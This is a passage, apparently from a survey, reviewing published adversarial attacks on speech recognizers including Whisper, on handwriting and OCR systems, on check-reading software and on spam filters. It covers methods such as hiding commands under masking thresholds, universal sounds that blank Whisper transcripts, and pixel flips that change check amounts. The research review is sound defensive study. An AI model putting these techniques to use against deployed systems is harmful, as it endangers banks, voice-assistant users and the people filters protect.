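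People cannot hear a quiet sound when a louder one at a similar frequency covers it. This effect is called masking, and MP3 compression uses it to save space by discarding sounds that a listener would not hear. An attacker can use the same calculations to find where an added sound would go unheard. For instance, a loud vowel can cover a fairly strong change near its own frequencies, while a much weaker change in a pause would stand out.

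Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took their hearing thresholds from the MP3 standard. They calculated how much sound they could add at each frame and frequency before a person would hear it. They then scaled the gradient to allow larger changes where the added sound was further below the threshold, and no further change where it had reached the threshold.

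Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, an open-source toolkit that works differently from DeepSpeech. Kaldi's network estimates which speech sounds each frame contains, and a separate program searches for the most likely sequence of words. An attacker can therefore choose when each sound of the target sentence should occur. The researchers first spread the sounds evenly over the recording. They later used forced alignment, a tool from speech recognition training, to find the timing that best fitted the existing speech.

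They measured the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, so here a low rate means a successful attack:

| Version of the attack | Word error rate against the target | Average excess over the hearing thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing thresholds | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| Hearing thresholds, even timing | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| Hearing thresholds, forced alignment | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

Masking made the attack quieter but much less reliable, and better timing restored some of the reliability. The versions that used masking thresholds allowed the change to exceed them by up to 20 decibels. The error rate fell to 5% with an allowance of 40 decibels and twice as many steps, and rose to 129% with no allowance, although some individual attacks still succeeded at that setting. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. Schönherr and colleagues report a best success rate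 of 98%, and a ten-second file took less than two minutes on a desktop processor. Their listeners understood the original words as well as before and did not make out any of the hidden sentences.

Qin and colleagues used masking without making their attack less reliable. They attacked Lingvo, a recognizer that writes a transcript one piece at a time instead of labelling every frame. Their attack first finds a fairly quiet sound that produces the target sentence, much as Carlini and Wagner did. It then drops the limit on peak loudness and penalizes only the part of the sound that rises above the masking threshold. During this second stage, the program increases the penalty every 20 steps if the attack still works and reduces it every 50 steps if the attack has stopped working.

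All 1,000 attacks succeeded, with full sentences as targets. To keep the task realistic, Qin and colleagues chose targets about as long as the original sentences. Their listening tests gave these results:

| Listeners' judgment | Unaltered clip | Carlini and Wagner's method | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clip contains noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| The clip is identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

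Listeners asked to pick the more natural of two clips chose the original over the masked version 66% of the time. People who hear only the altered clip will probably suspect nothing, but they have a modest chance of noticing the change if they can compare the clip with the original. Researchers limit distortion in images with caps on pixel changes. Speech needs a different measure, but with a suitable one the changes can be nearly as hard to notice as those in images.

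### Playing the attack through the air

All these attacks feed a sound file straight into the recognizer. When the sound is played in a room, the microphone also picks up reflections from the walls, which are delayed, weaker copies of the sound. If a room returns one echo at half strength, two samples late, a sound with the values 10, 20 and 30 arrives as 10, 20, 35, 10 and 15. An attack that depends on exact sample values would probably fail under these conditions.

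The list of echoes is called the room impulse response. It depends on the room's size, walls and furniture, and on the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, so an attacker can rarely know it in advance.

The usual answer is expectation over transformation, a method from image research. Its best-known product is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labels a rifle from almost every angle. The researchers behind it did not optimize for one photograph but for the average over many views. For speech, the attacker minimizes the average loss over many rooms:

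average over rooms t of loss(t(x + δ), target phrase)

The program draws a random room at each step and follows the gradient for that room. Over thousands of steps the quirks of single rooms cancel out, so the program doesn't need to calculate the whole average.

Qin and colleagues simulated 1,000 rooms for building their attacks and another 100 for testing them. In the test rooms, Carlini and Wagner's method and Qin's masked attack never produced the target sentence. Attacks built to work on average across the 1,000 rooms succeeded 63% of the time, or 65% when the added sound was allowed to be slightly louder. The recognizer was less reliable on ordinary speech, transcribing only 31% of unaltered recordings perfectly in the same test rooms.

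However, all listeners heard noise in the attacks built for many rooms. Adding masking reduced this to 83% but also lowered the success rate to 50%. Image attacks involve a similar trade-off. Qin and colleagues note that attacks on photographs of physical objects need over 16 times as much distortion as digital ones. They tested only simulated rooms and say that their audio examples do not yet work fully over the air.

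In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) tested an attack on Kaldi in real rooms. They built the audio files using simulated rooms, each described by ten numbers: three for its dimensions, three each for the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and one for how long echoes last. They report that the files worked in different rooms, at distances of several metres, and even when the microphone picked up only reflections. Files built with simulated rooms were more robust than files built with measured ones, so the attacker did not need to visit the room. Earlier attacks needed physical access, worked only in a chamber that absorbs echoes, or used commands that people could recognize once told what to listen for.

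The threat model lets the attacker prepare a batch of audio files and play only the most robust ones. This is realistic for an attack planned in advance, but a typical file would do worse than the selected ones.

When audio is played over the air, it is also easier to cause an arbitrary error than a chosen one. In 2017, Cisse and colleagues played altered clips to an Android phone, and Google's voice service mistranscribed them even though the researchers had no access to its model. But they printed only a few examples and gave no success rate.

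### Ordinary noise and attacks on Whisper

DeepSpeech and Kaldi belong to an older generation than Whisper, which OpenAI trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed audio and released in 2022. Whisper handles noisy recordings and unfamiliar speakers well, so one might expect it to resist adversarial attacks too.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested that expectation. They measured added sound by its signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the speech with that of the addition. (A higher number therefore means a quieter addition, the reverse of Carlini and Wagner's scale.) At 0 decibels the two are equally strong. At 40 decibels the addition has a hundredth of the speech's amplitude. They compared random noise at 0 decibels with an untargeted attack by projected gradient descent at 40 decibels, using 75 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection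 of audiobook recordings. For reference, they included a smaller recognizer from the SpeechBrain toolkit that had trained only on LibriSpeech:

| Model | WER, unaltered | WER, random noise as strong as the speech | WER, attack at a hundredth of the speech's amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
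| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

Whisper small and the SpeechBrain model are similar in size and in accuracy on clean speech. Whisper small did much better in random noise, but the attack degraded both models about equally. Olivier and Raj conclude that training on huge amounts of varied audio protects a recognizer from ordinary noise but not from an attacker.

As with images, the direction of a change matters more than its size. Varied training data can make a recognizer more resistant to ordinary noise, but an attacker can still use the gradient to find a harmful direction. The comparison uses only one reference model, however. Within the Whisper family, errors from both noise and attacks fell as the models grew, so larger models do gain some resistance to attack. That protection is still weak if an adversarial signal with a hundredth of the speech's amplitude does as much damage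 as noise as strong as the speech.

Targeted attacks also worked but took more effort. Carlini and Wagner's method had trouble with Whisper at first because the first word piece of the transcript was especially hard to change, so Olivier and Raj doubled its weight in the loss. They then tried to make 17 clips transcribe as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". Between 9 and 17 attempts succeeded, depending on the model, including 14 on Whisper large. The multilingual models were more resistant than most of the English-only ones. These figures are rough because they come from only 17 clips. Olivier and Raj also say they counted only attacks with a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, but the average ratios they list for the two largest multilingual models are 29.5 and 26.6.

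Whisper is easiest to attack at the step most like image classification, when a multilingual model picks the language from a fixed list before transcribing. Olivier and Raj needed only 30 gradient steps, at 45 decibels, to make it pick the wrong language, compared with 2,000 to make it transcribe a chosen sentence. The medium-sized model then wrote a mixture of two languages, and its error rate for Armenian and Lithuanian rose above 100%. The effect was smaller for English and Italian, which are better represented in its training data. Recognizers seem harder to steer mainly when the attacker must dictate a whole sentence, and a choice from a fixed list inside the system is easier to change.

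Whisper remains vulnerable to newer attacks. One in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), for example, used audio crafted using Whisper small to raise the word error rate of undefended Whisper large to 53%.

### One sound for every recording

A universal perturbation is a single change that works on many inputs. Researchers had already found universal perturbations for images by 2018, when Carlini and Wagner listed whether they exist for speech as an open question. A universal perturbation for speech would remove a major practical obstacle, because the attacker could prepare it before anyone spoke.

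Neekhara and colleagues produced a universal perturbation in 2019, a single sound that causes recognition errors when added to different recordings. Others then removed the need to start the sound at the same moment as the speech. Olivier and Raj also made a universal version of their language attack, which raised Whisper's error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points in every language they tried.

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, added a short sound before the speech and left the speech unchanged. Whisper generates a transcript one token at a time and stops when it produces an end-of-text token, so the transcript is empty if that token comes first. Raina and colleagues used gradient descent to find a sound that makes the end-of-text token the most probable first token for as many recordings as possible.

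A 0.64-second sound can make the speech recognizer Whisper return a blank transcript. Researchers capped the sound's amplitude to keep it quieter than normal speech, and it probably resembles a short burst of static. They trained a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, and between 97.8% and 99.7% of new recordings came out blank. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The trained sounds also produced blank transcripts for more than 90% of recordings from three other collections, which included lectures and television broadcasts. The researchers did not test Whisper large.

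To see how the attack worked, Raina and colleagues measured how strongly the first piece of the transcript depended on each part of the audio. On the medium model, the added sound had more than 20 times as much influence as the speech when the attack succeeded, but less influence than the speech when it failed. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, and even when it failed, the transcripts lost many words.

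The result agrees with Carlini and Wagner's finding that silence is the easiest target. It doesn't show that a universal sound could force a chosen sentence as reliably. The effect also depended on the task. When the multilingual medium model translated foreign speech into English, the same sound silenced only 10% to 51% of recordings, depending on the language. According to *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025), an attacker targeting the smaller Whisper models can make the sound less audible and keep most of its effect.

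### Attacking live speech

A universal sound can't adapt to what someone is saying, while an attack tailored to one recording normally can't be made until the recording exists. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, tried to tailor the sound in advance by predicting what the speaker would say. Their system transcribes the first few seconds of speech, and a language model, Llama 3 8B, predicts the next words. A separate network then turns the audio and the predicted text into three seconds of interfering sound.

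The attack was untargeted and aimed at wav2vec 2.0, a recognizer that uses CTC. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, it raised the word error rate from 2% to 36%, while random noise at the same level changed the rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points. A universal sound raised the rate to 17% under the same conditions, and the best earlier method for live speech raised it to 12%.

The 36% figure applies only if the interfering sound is ready instantly, but the system took 0.6 seconds on average to produce it. With delays of half a second or one second, the error rate was between 11% and 21%, depending on how much speech the system had heard first, while the universal sound produced rates between 10% and 19%. In one of these settings, the attack worked better without any text. It also did not need the language model's predictions to be right, since replacing them with a transcript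 of the upcoming words usually made the attack weaker.

At zero delay, the live attack also beat projected gradient descent, which had access to the entire recording but reached only 17%. An attacker with all the information should do at least as well as one who has to guess, so the comparison attack was probably weaker than it could have been. Xie and colleagues ran no listening test, and their added sound has ten times the amplitude of Olivier and Raj's relative to the speech, so people may well notice it. The added sound also had almost no effect on Whisper small.

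## Whether handwriting recognition fails in the same way as other image recognition

Handwriting is more comparable to photographs than speech is, because a scanned character is already an image. But a page of writing has few shades between ink and paper, which affects both attacks and defenses. For a time, this made handwritten digits seem to be the only case where a defense had worked.

### Why thresholding protects digits

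Nearly every pixel in an MNIST digit is close to 0 or 1. A program can therefore clean the image by thresholding, which sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and all others to 1. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3, a background pixel at 0.02 can rise only to 0.32 and a stroke pixel at 0.97 can fall only to 0.67, so thresholding still sets them to 0 and 1. Only a grey pixel at the edge of a stroke, at 0.45 for instance, can cross the threshold. Thresholding a colour photograph would remove most of the picture along with the noise.

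Mądry and colleagues found in 2017 that a network could learn this trick by itself through adversarial training, in which it trains on attacked images that software regenerates as the network learns. An ordinary network read 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. The adversarially trained network read 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. The same method worked much less well on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.8% under attack, even though the attack was allowed to change each pixel by much less.

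When they inspected the digit network, they saw that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it didn't combine neighbouring pixels at all. It computed

max(0, α · x − β)

for each pixel x, where α and β are fixed numbers. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a pixel at 0.1 gives zero, and it still gives zero after an attacker raises it to 0.4. In effect, the network worked from three copies of the digit, each thresholded at a different level.

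The network learned these filters through adversarial training. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, projected gradient descent fooled it on every test image. The adversarially trained network's accuracy also dropped sharply once the attacker could change pixels by slightly more than the 0.3 used in training.

### Robust under one measure only

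Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, argued that even recognizing handwritten digits robustly remained an unsolved problem. They found that Mądry's network was as easy to fool as an undefended one when changes were measured by L2 distance or by the number of altered pixels. It also confidently labelled unrecognizable images as digits. Thresholding the input gave almost as much protection as Mądry's defence.

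The way the budgets are calculated helps to explain this. A cap of 0.3 per pixel lets an attacker change all 784 pixels at once, for a total L2 distance of 8.4, but not turn any pixel from black to white. Flipping seven pixels completely gives an L2 distance of only about 2.6, and each of those pixels crosses any threshold between black and white.

Mądry and colleagues had reported the opposite for L2. Their network kept fairly good accuracy up to a distance of 4.5, at which they thought the altered digits could confuse people too. Differences between the attacks probably explain the disagreement. A thresholding filter has a gradient of zero for every pixel below its threshold, so projected gradient descent can stall. Schott and colleagues added attacks that need only the model's predictions. One, the pointwise attack, adds black and white dots to the image until the model misclassifies it.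 It then restores the original pixels one by one, keeping each restoration only if the model is still wrong, until it can restore no more.

Schott and colleagues proposed a classifier with a separate image-generating model for each digit. The program finds the closest imitation of the input that each of the ten models can produce, then chooses the digit whose model fits best. They reported the best results so far under all three distance measures. Most of the changes that fooled this classifier also made the image look more like the wrong digit, so its mistakes were closer to those a person might make. However, they could not rule out stronger attacks, and the ranking depended on how much each pixel could change. At a cap of 0.3 per pixel, Mądry's network did better than the version of their classifier that thresholds its input, but at 0.35 the order would have reversed.

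Later work, such as *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024), trained models against several distance measures together instead of treating robustness as a single property. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranks CIFAR-10 models under four measures, and a different model comes first under each, so robustness depends on the measure outside digit recognition too. A single measure can be more misleading for digits, however. *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) compared a digit classifier with a CIFAR-10 classifier and found that the digit classifier withstood larger L2 changes, but an attacker could fool it by altering fewer pixels.

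### When pixels can only flip

Many systems that read documents convert the page to black and white before recognizing the text, which removes the faint changes that image attacks normally rely on. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) attacked such systems by switching pixels between black and white.

The basic method needs no gradient. It tries flipping each pixel in turn, measures the model's confidence in the correct answer after each flip, and keeps the flip that lowers this confidence the most. It repeats this process until the model's answer changes or the number of kept flips reaches a limit, which was one fifth of the average number of foreground pixels per character.

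A lone black dot on white paper is easy to see, so a refined version of the attack, called SCAR, flips only pixels on the border between black and white, where a change looks like a slightly rough edge. SCAR also uses fewer queries by first trying the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and any pixels that had a large effect in the previous round.

Thresholding MNIST digits to black and white removes every small change to a pixel's brightness, but a standard network was still easy to fool on the thresholded images. The basic method fooled it on 80% of them by flipping at most 7 of the 784 pixels. Another method, SCAR, needed slightly more flips but far fewer queries.

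Balkanski and colleagues then attacked a model that reads whole handwritten numbers. They trained it on 5,793 images of two- to eight-digit numbers from Uruguayan bank checks. The model combines image filters with an LSTM and, like many speech recognizers, uses the CTC loss. The results resembled those on single digits. An older attack that flips pixels at random positions succeeded less than 20% of the time, because it spread its changes over several digits and didn't alter any one of them enough.

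The researchers also licensed commercial software of the kind that major US banks use for checks deposited by phone. It has one model for the amount in figures and another for the amount in words, and it flags the check if the two amounts differ. An attacker must therefore make both models output the same wrong amount.

The attack first lowers both models' confidence in the true amount, so that other amounts appear among their predictions. It then takes the lower of the two models' scores for each of these amounts and targets the amount for which that score is highest. Suppose the figures model gives 901 a score of 30% and 701 a score of 20%, while the words model gives them 2% and 15%. The lower scores are 2% for 901 and 15% for 701, so the attack targets 701.

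This worked on 19 of 111 checks, or 17%. In one example, the software read a check for $401 as $701. Where both models were at least 50% confident in the wrong amount, the attack had flipped about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on images about 1,000 pixels wide. It used more than 10,000 queries on average for each of these checks. It also relied on the software revealing its confidence, which a bank could hide. Requiring two readings to agree made the attack much harder but did not stop it.

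Balkanski and colleagues also proved that two-colour images don't have to be this fragile. For ten classes and 784 pixels, their formula guarantees that there is a linear classifier for which at least one image per class keeps its label after any 165 pixels are flipped. They chose the classifier's weights at random, so there is no reason to think it could read digits. But the proof shows that the weakness comes from the classifiers people train, not from two-colour images themselves.

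These results also show that discrete input alone doesn't protect a model, which weakens one argument for treating text as a separate case. A black-and-white pixel has only two values, so it is as discrete as a letter, yet a simple search over pixel flips still finds very small changes that fool the model. The more important difference may be how much each symbol matters to the reader, who will hardly notice one changed pixel among hundreds but reads every word.

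### Reading a whole line

Most handwriting is not a series of isolated characters, but the best evidence on systems that read a whole line at a time comes from printed text. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source program for optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into digital text. Its network, trained with the CTC loss, applies image filters to a line of text, passes the result through four LSTM layers, and outputs a sequence of character probabilities.

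Song and Shmatikov found that altering letters one at a time and pasting them into a line fails to fool Tesseract, because its LSTM layers use the neighbouring letters to recognize each one. A change that makes Tesseract read "include" as "exclude" may not make it read "internally" as "externally", although both need "in" to become "ex". They therefore optimized the whole line together, minimizing the CTC loss for the target text plus the squared change to the pixels. Carlini and Wagner used nearly the same formula for speech.

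Song and Shmatikov chose 120 pairs of words that look similar but have opposite meanings, such as "ascend" and "descend", and rendered them in 16 font styles. Their attack made Tesseract return the opposite word for 88% to 97% of the images in 15 of the styles, and for 79% in plain Courier. In an email about Afghanistan, the attack made Tesseract read "increase" as "decrease" in two places, which reversed the message. They could also change dates, times and names.

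The result is a targeted attack on a sequence, as in speech. Carlini and Wagner could make a speech recognizer output any phrase, but the OCR targets had to look somewhat like the original words. Song and Shmatikov point out that engineers build speech recognizers to cope with noise, while Tesseract rejects images when it detects too much noise. In one case, it rejected an altered image of the word "implicitly" whose L2 distance from the original was 2.34, less than the average for successful attacks in any of the styles.

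This intolerance of noise also hampered attacks using printed images. Changes to an image must be strong to survive printing and scanning, but strong changes tend to make Tesseract reject the image. Song and Shmatikov got Tesseract to read one printed and scanned image of "superiority" as "inferiority", with changes about five times as large as in the digital attack.

Their images also failed to fool other OCR programs. One of these, OCRopus, thresholds each pixel before recognition, which removes almost all of the perturbation. Thresholding protected the digits in the same way, but its protection is limited. Two years later, Balkanski and colleagues made Tesseract misread about half of 100 printed four-letter words as other English words by flipping a single pixel in each. They had expected printed text to be harder to attack than handwriting.

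An attack on an OCR program can also affect software that uses its output. Song and Shmatikov altered images of film reviews so that Tesseract replaced words in its transcripts, which misled a classifier that judges whether a review is positive. On reviews that the classifier had originally labelled correctly, its accuracy fell to 5% for one collection and 0% for another. A person looking at the altered images still sees the original reviews.

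Perturbations are also harder to hide on white paper, where even weak grey noise shows up. Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) got around this in *FAWA* by hiding the perturbation in a watermark, such as the pale stamps that mark documents as confidential or urgent. Their program first runs an ordinary attack to find where changes matter most. It then places a watermark there and allows further changes only inside it.

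Chen and colleagues report that their watermark attack fooled Calamari-OCR, another program that reads whole lines of print, in every case. The attack needed 60% less perturbation and 78% fewer steps on average than existing methods. The watermark is plainly visible, so the attack depends on readers taking it for a normal part of the document, which a cap on pixel changes doesn't measure.

### The Arabic character study

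*Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition* (El Khayati, Semma and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters to measure how much an attack changes an image. The study tested only black-box attacks, using four small networks designed for phones and similar devices and trained on two collections of single handwritten characters.

El Khayati and colleagues' most effective attack, Pixle, rearranges pixels within the image. On the first collection, IFHCDB, it succeeded on 94% to 100% of the characters that each network had classified correctly. They describe the changes in their attacks as almost imperceptible to the human eye, but they report no test with readers and give neither the strength of the noise nor a budget for the attacks.

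Their results on the second collection, AHCD, give reason to doubt the description. The table shows the percentage of characters that each network read correctly:

| Network | Unaltered | Random noise | Square attack | Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 94.91 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 0.21 |
| SqueezeNet | 95.00 | 7.65 | 5.69 | 84.13 |
| ShuffleNet | 95.15 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.51 |
| MnasNet | 86.13 | 9.05 | 2.80 | 0.06 |

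The square attack changes square patches of the image and queries the network to see which changes help. Several accuracies under this attack, and two under random noise, are close to 3.5%. El Khayati and colleagues don't say how many classes the collection has, but the Arabic alphabet has 28 letters, and the 3,360 test images would divide evenly into 120 per letter. A network that gave the same answer for every image would then get 120 right, or 3.57%. ShuffleNet scored exactly that under random noise, and 3.54% corresponds to 119 images.

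These networks had therefore probably stopped distinguishing between characters. Nobody had chosen the direction of the random noise, so it was not adversarial. If noise alone reduces a network's accuracy to chance, the similar result for the square attack is little evidence of a weakness that only an attacker could exploit.

The noise may have been strong enough to trouble people as well. Szegedy and colleagues' noisy digits became hardly readable to people well before the network's accuracy fell to chance. But the collapse in accuracy doesn't prove that the noise was that strong. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) reports that digit networks with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales signals between layers, often stay accurate under weak noise and then fail abruptly at a moderate level. Without knowing the noise strength or how well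 people could read the noisy images, we can't tell which explanation is right.

Pixle is more convincing evidence of a real attack because it pushed the accuracy of three of the networks well below chance, which requires a change suited to each image. Comparing it with the seven flips that fooled the digit network would require a count of the pixels it moved. Against SqueezeNet on AHCD, Pixle succeeded on only 11% of characters, although random noise reduced the same network to 7.65% accuracy.

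El Khayati and colleagues also crafted adversarial images on a fifth network, EfficientNet, and tested them on the other four. The effect varied widely. On IFHCDB, for example, MobileNet kept about 85% accuracy while MnasNet fell to 4%. The one-step and many-step versions of the gradient attack gave almost identical results in every case, which is surprising because they usually differ so much in strength. The study supports the claim that small Arabic character recognizers are fragile, but not that attackers can exploit this without readers noticing.

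### Signatures

Unlike a system that reads handwriting, a signature verifier compares a signature with known examples from the same person and decides whether it is genuine. An attacker may want it to accept a forgery or reject a real signature. Tamura and colleagues cite three studies showing that attacks work on verifiers that use scanned signatures. The studies include a white-box attack that aims for false acceptances and a black-box attack that changes only one region of the image. These verifiers take images as input, so their failures fit the pattern of other image models, but the harm is different because an accepted forgery can authorize a payment or contract.

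### Editing the path of the pen

Online recognizers are a better test of whether the form of the input matters. Tamura and colleagues propose temporal editing, which works in rounds, as an alternative to jittery noise.

In each round, the program inserts one point and deletes another, so the sequence keeps its length. The positions depend on salience, a score for how strongly each moment of writing supports the correct label. To calculate salience, the program measures how much strengthening each of the network's internal features would raise the output for that label. It then adds up the features active at each moment, weighted by this effect.

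The program inserts a new point halfway between the two neighbouring points with the lowest average salience, and deletes the point with the highest. It never deletes the first or last point, or the one it has just inserted. The rounds continue until the label changes or the program reaches a set limit. Here is one round on a path of six points, with invented scores:

| Point | Position | Salience | Edit |
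|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.1 | Insert (0.5, 0.5) after this point |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.2 | None |
| 3 | (2, 2) | 0.3 | None |
| 4 | (3, 1) | 0.9 | Delete |
| 5 | (4, 0) | 0.4 | None |
| 6 | (5, 0) | 0.5 | None |

The drawn line stays the same, because the deleted point lay on a straight stretch between its neighbours. But the second, third and fourth entries in the sequence that the recognizer receives have all changed. The fourth entry went from (3, 1) to (2, 2), a shift of one unit in each coordinate. A cap on the change to each number would rule out this edit, even though nobody could see it. Deleting point 3 instead would have cut off the peak of the stroke.

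Tamura and colleagues used two public collections. Unipen provided digits, capital letters and lowercase letters, with 1,235 to 1,300 test samples in each group. CASIA-OLHWDB provided 3,755 different Chinese characters from 300 writers, with 224,559 test samples of varying length.

They built every attack on a surrogate model, a convolutional network that slides small filters along the pen path. They then tried each altered character once on three other models. One was a second convolutional network, one was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the path both forwards and backwards, and one was a Transformer, which weighs all points against each other. All attacks were untargeted. These are the accuracies on Unipen digits, in per cent:

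| Attack | Surrogate | Second convolutional network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 73.8 | 82.8 | 95.6 | 92.9 |
| Projected gradient descent | 12.4 | 74.2 | 95.1 | 92.0 |
| Carlini and Wagner's image attack | 0.69 | 93.9 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Best noise attack designed for transfer | 67.5 | 71.2 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| Temporal editing | 25.5 | 58.2 | 70.2 | 68.8 |

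When the attacker knows the model, image methods work on pen paths much as they do on pictures. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the accuracy of the surrogate, the model known to the attacker, to less than 1%, but it barely affected the Transformer, which still classified 97.1% of the same altered digits correctly. Tamura and colleagues attribute this to the attack's search for the smallest change, which exploits details of one model. Temporal editing did less damage to the surrogate but lowered the Transformer's accuracy to 68.8%.

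The difference was larger for Chinese characters. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy to 0.71% on the surrogate but only to 93.0% on the Transformer, while temporal editing reduced it to 29.2% and 47.9%. Of the three unseen models, the Transformer was harmed most by temporal editing on Chinese characters, although according to the paper's text the attack transfers best to the other convolutional network, as one would expect from a similar design. That is true for digits. Temporal editing was the strongest attack on the unseen models in every group of characters, except for one narrow loss on lowercase letters.

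Tamura and colleagues suggest that temporal editing transfers because salience identifies the parts of a character that different models rely on. To test the role of salience, they also chose edits by the size of the gradient at each point. This version was weaker, leaving the surrogate with 64.6% accuracy on digits and the LSTM with 88.8%. It also distorted the digits less, so part of salience's advantage may come from making larger changes. Distortion can't be the whole explanation, because the noise attacks distorted the digits more than temporal editing did and still transferred worse.

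Distortion was measured by drawing the original and altered characters as images and computing their structural similarity, a score that equals 1 when two images are identical. Digits altered by temporal editing scored 0.75 on average. Most of the noise attacks scored between 0.52 and 0.58, but Carlini and Wagner's attack scored 0.76. So although temporal editing had an advantage in transfer, it did not preserve the look of the digits better than Carlini and Wagner's attack did.

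The recognizer's label for some characters changed after a single round of deletions, and these characters looked almost identical to the originals. Others needed many rounds, and repeated deletions in the same part of a stroke can alter its shape. Tamura and colleagues found that the recognizer often classified an edited 9 as a 1 or a 7. If the deletions had removed much of the loop at the top of the 9, a person might also read it as a 1 or a 7, and it would not be an adversarial example.

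Only human readers can settle that question, and Tamura and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work. They also do not cover words or sentences, where a recognizer could use the surrounding letters to correct a misread character, or could misread neighbouring characters because of one error, as Tesseract does.

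## Whether text classifiers can be attacked in the same sense

Spammers were changing their messages to fool text classifiers years before researchers altered photographs to fool deep networks. Email filters had learned which words were typical of spam, so spammers broke those words up with punctuation and added words typical of ordinary mail. Anyone could see these changes, but that hardly mattered to spammers as long as the advertisement arrived and was still readable.

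### Spam filters in 2004 and 2005

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this contest as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, the usual choice for spam at the time. In simplified form, it gives each word a score,

log( frequency of the word in spam / frequency of the word in legitimate mail )

and blocks a message if its scores add up to more than a threshold. Suppose "free" scores 2.0 and "pills" 3.0, for a total of 5.0, and the threshold is 1.0. A spammer who adds "syllabus" (−1.6), "grammar" (−1.5) and "conference" (−1.2) brings the total down to 0.7, and the message gets through.

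Dalvi and colleagues used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. Their simulated spammer knew every score in the filter. They also built a second filter that anticipated the spammer, by working out which spam messages an attacker might have turned into the one it had received. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got past each filter:

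| What the spammer could do | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The synonyms came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Swapping words worked less well than adding them, but it still got 85% of the spam through. The second filter had an unrealistic advantage, because it knew the spammer's options and costs while the spammer expected an ordinary filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, their strategies never stabilized. Spammers dropped words that had stopped helping through overuse, and those words then became useful again.

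A real spammer doesn't know the filter's scores. Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume otherwise in *Adversarial Learning*, and in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) they tested spammers who knew much less. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Like naive Bayes, a maximum entropy filter adds up a weight for each word, but training sets those weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

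A spammer with no access to the filter can guess which words will help by looking for those that are common in news articles or everyday English but rare in spam. A spammer who can send test messages does better, even if the only feedback is whether each one gets through. The method starts with a legitimate message and changes it into a spam message one word at a time until the filter blocks it. That version is only just over the threshold, so a single helpful word is enough to get it through again. The spammer then adds dictionary words to it one at a time and notes which ones work. Here is how many words it took to get half of the blocked spam through:

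| Spammer's method | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess from public word lists | 112 | 149 | None |
| First helpful words found | 59 | 20 | About 3,100 and 4,300 |
| Most helpful words found | 29 | 9 | About 62,000 and 69,000 |

Words picked at random from a dictionary instead made messages look more like spam. Lowd and Meek point out that many spammers were already padding their messages with random words, so the filters had learned to associate such words with spam.

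The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes before the attack, but it was easier to fool once the spammer could test words. It relied heavily on a few words, and the one most helpful to the spammer supplied 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through. These spam attacks relied on a few large contributions, unlike Goodfellow and colleagues' image attack. They show that a linear text classifier can be fragile, but not that imperceptible changes will fool it.

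### How HotFlip chooses a swap

Daniel Lowd later helped to bring gradient attacks to neural text classifiers. In *HotFlip*, he, Javid Ebrahimi and two colleagues used the gradient to estimate how much each possible character swap would raise the loss. In the row of zeros and a single 1 that stands for each character, replacing "d" with "P" lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The estimated gain is

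gradient at the new character's entry − gradient at the old character's entry

Take the word "mood", with invented gradients:

| Swap | Gradient, old character | Gradient, new character | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| m → f | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| d → n | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| d → t | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| d → P | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
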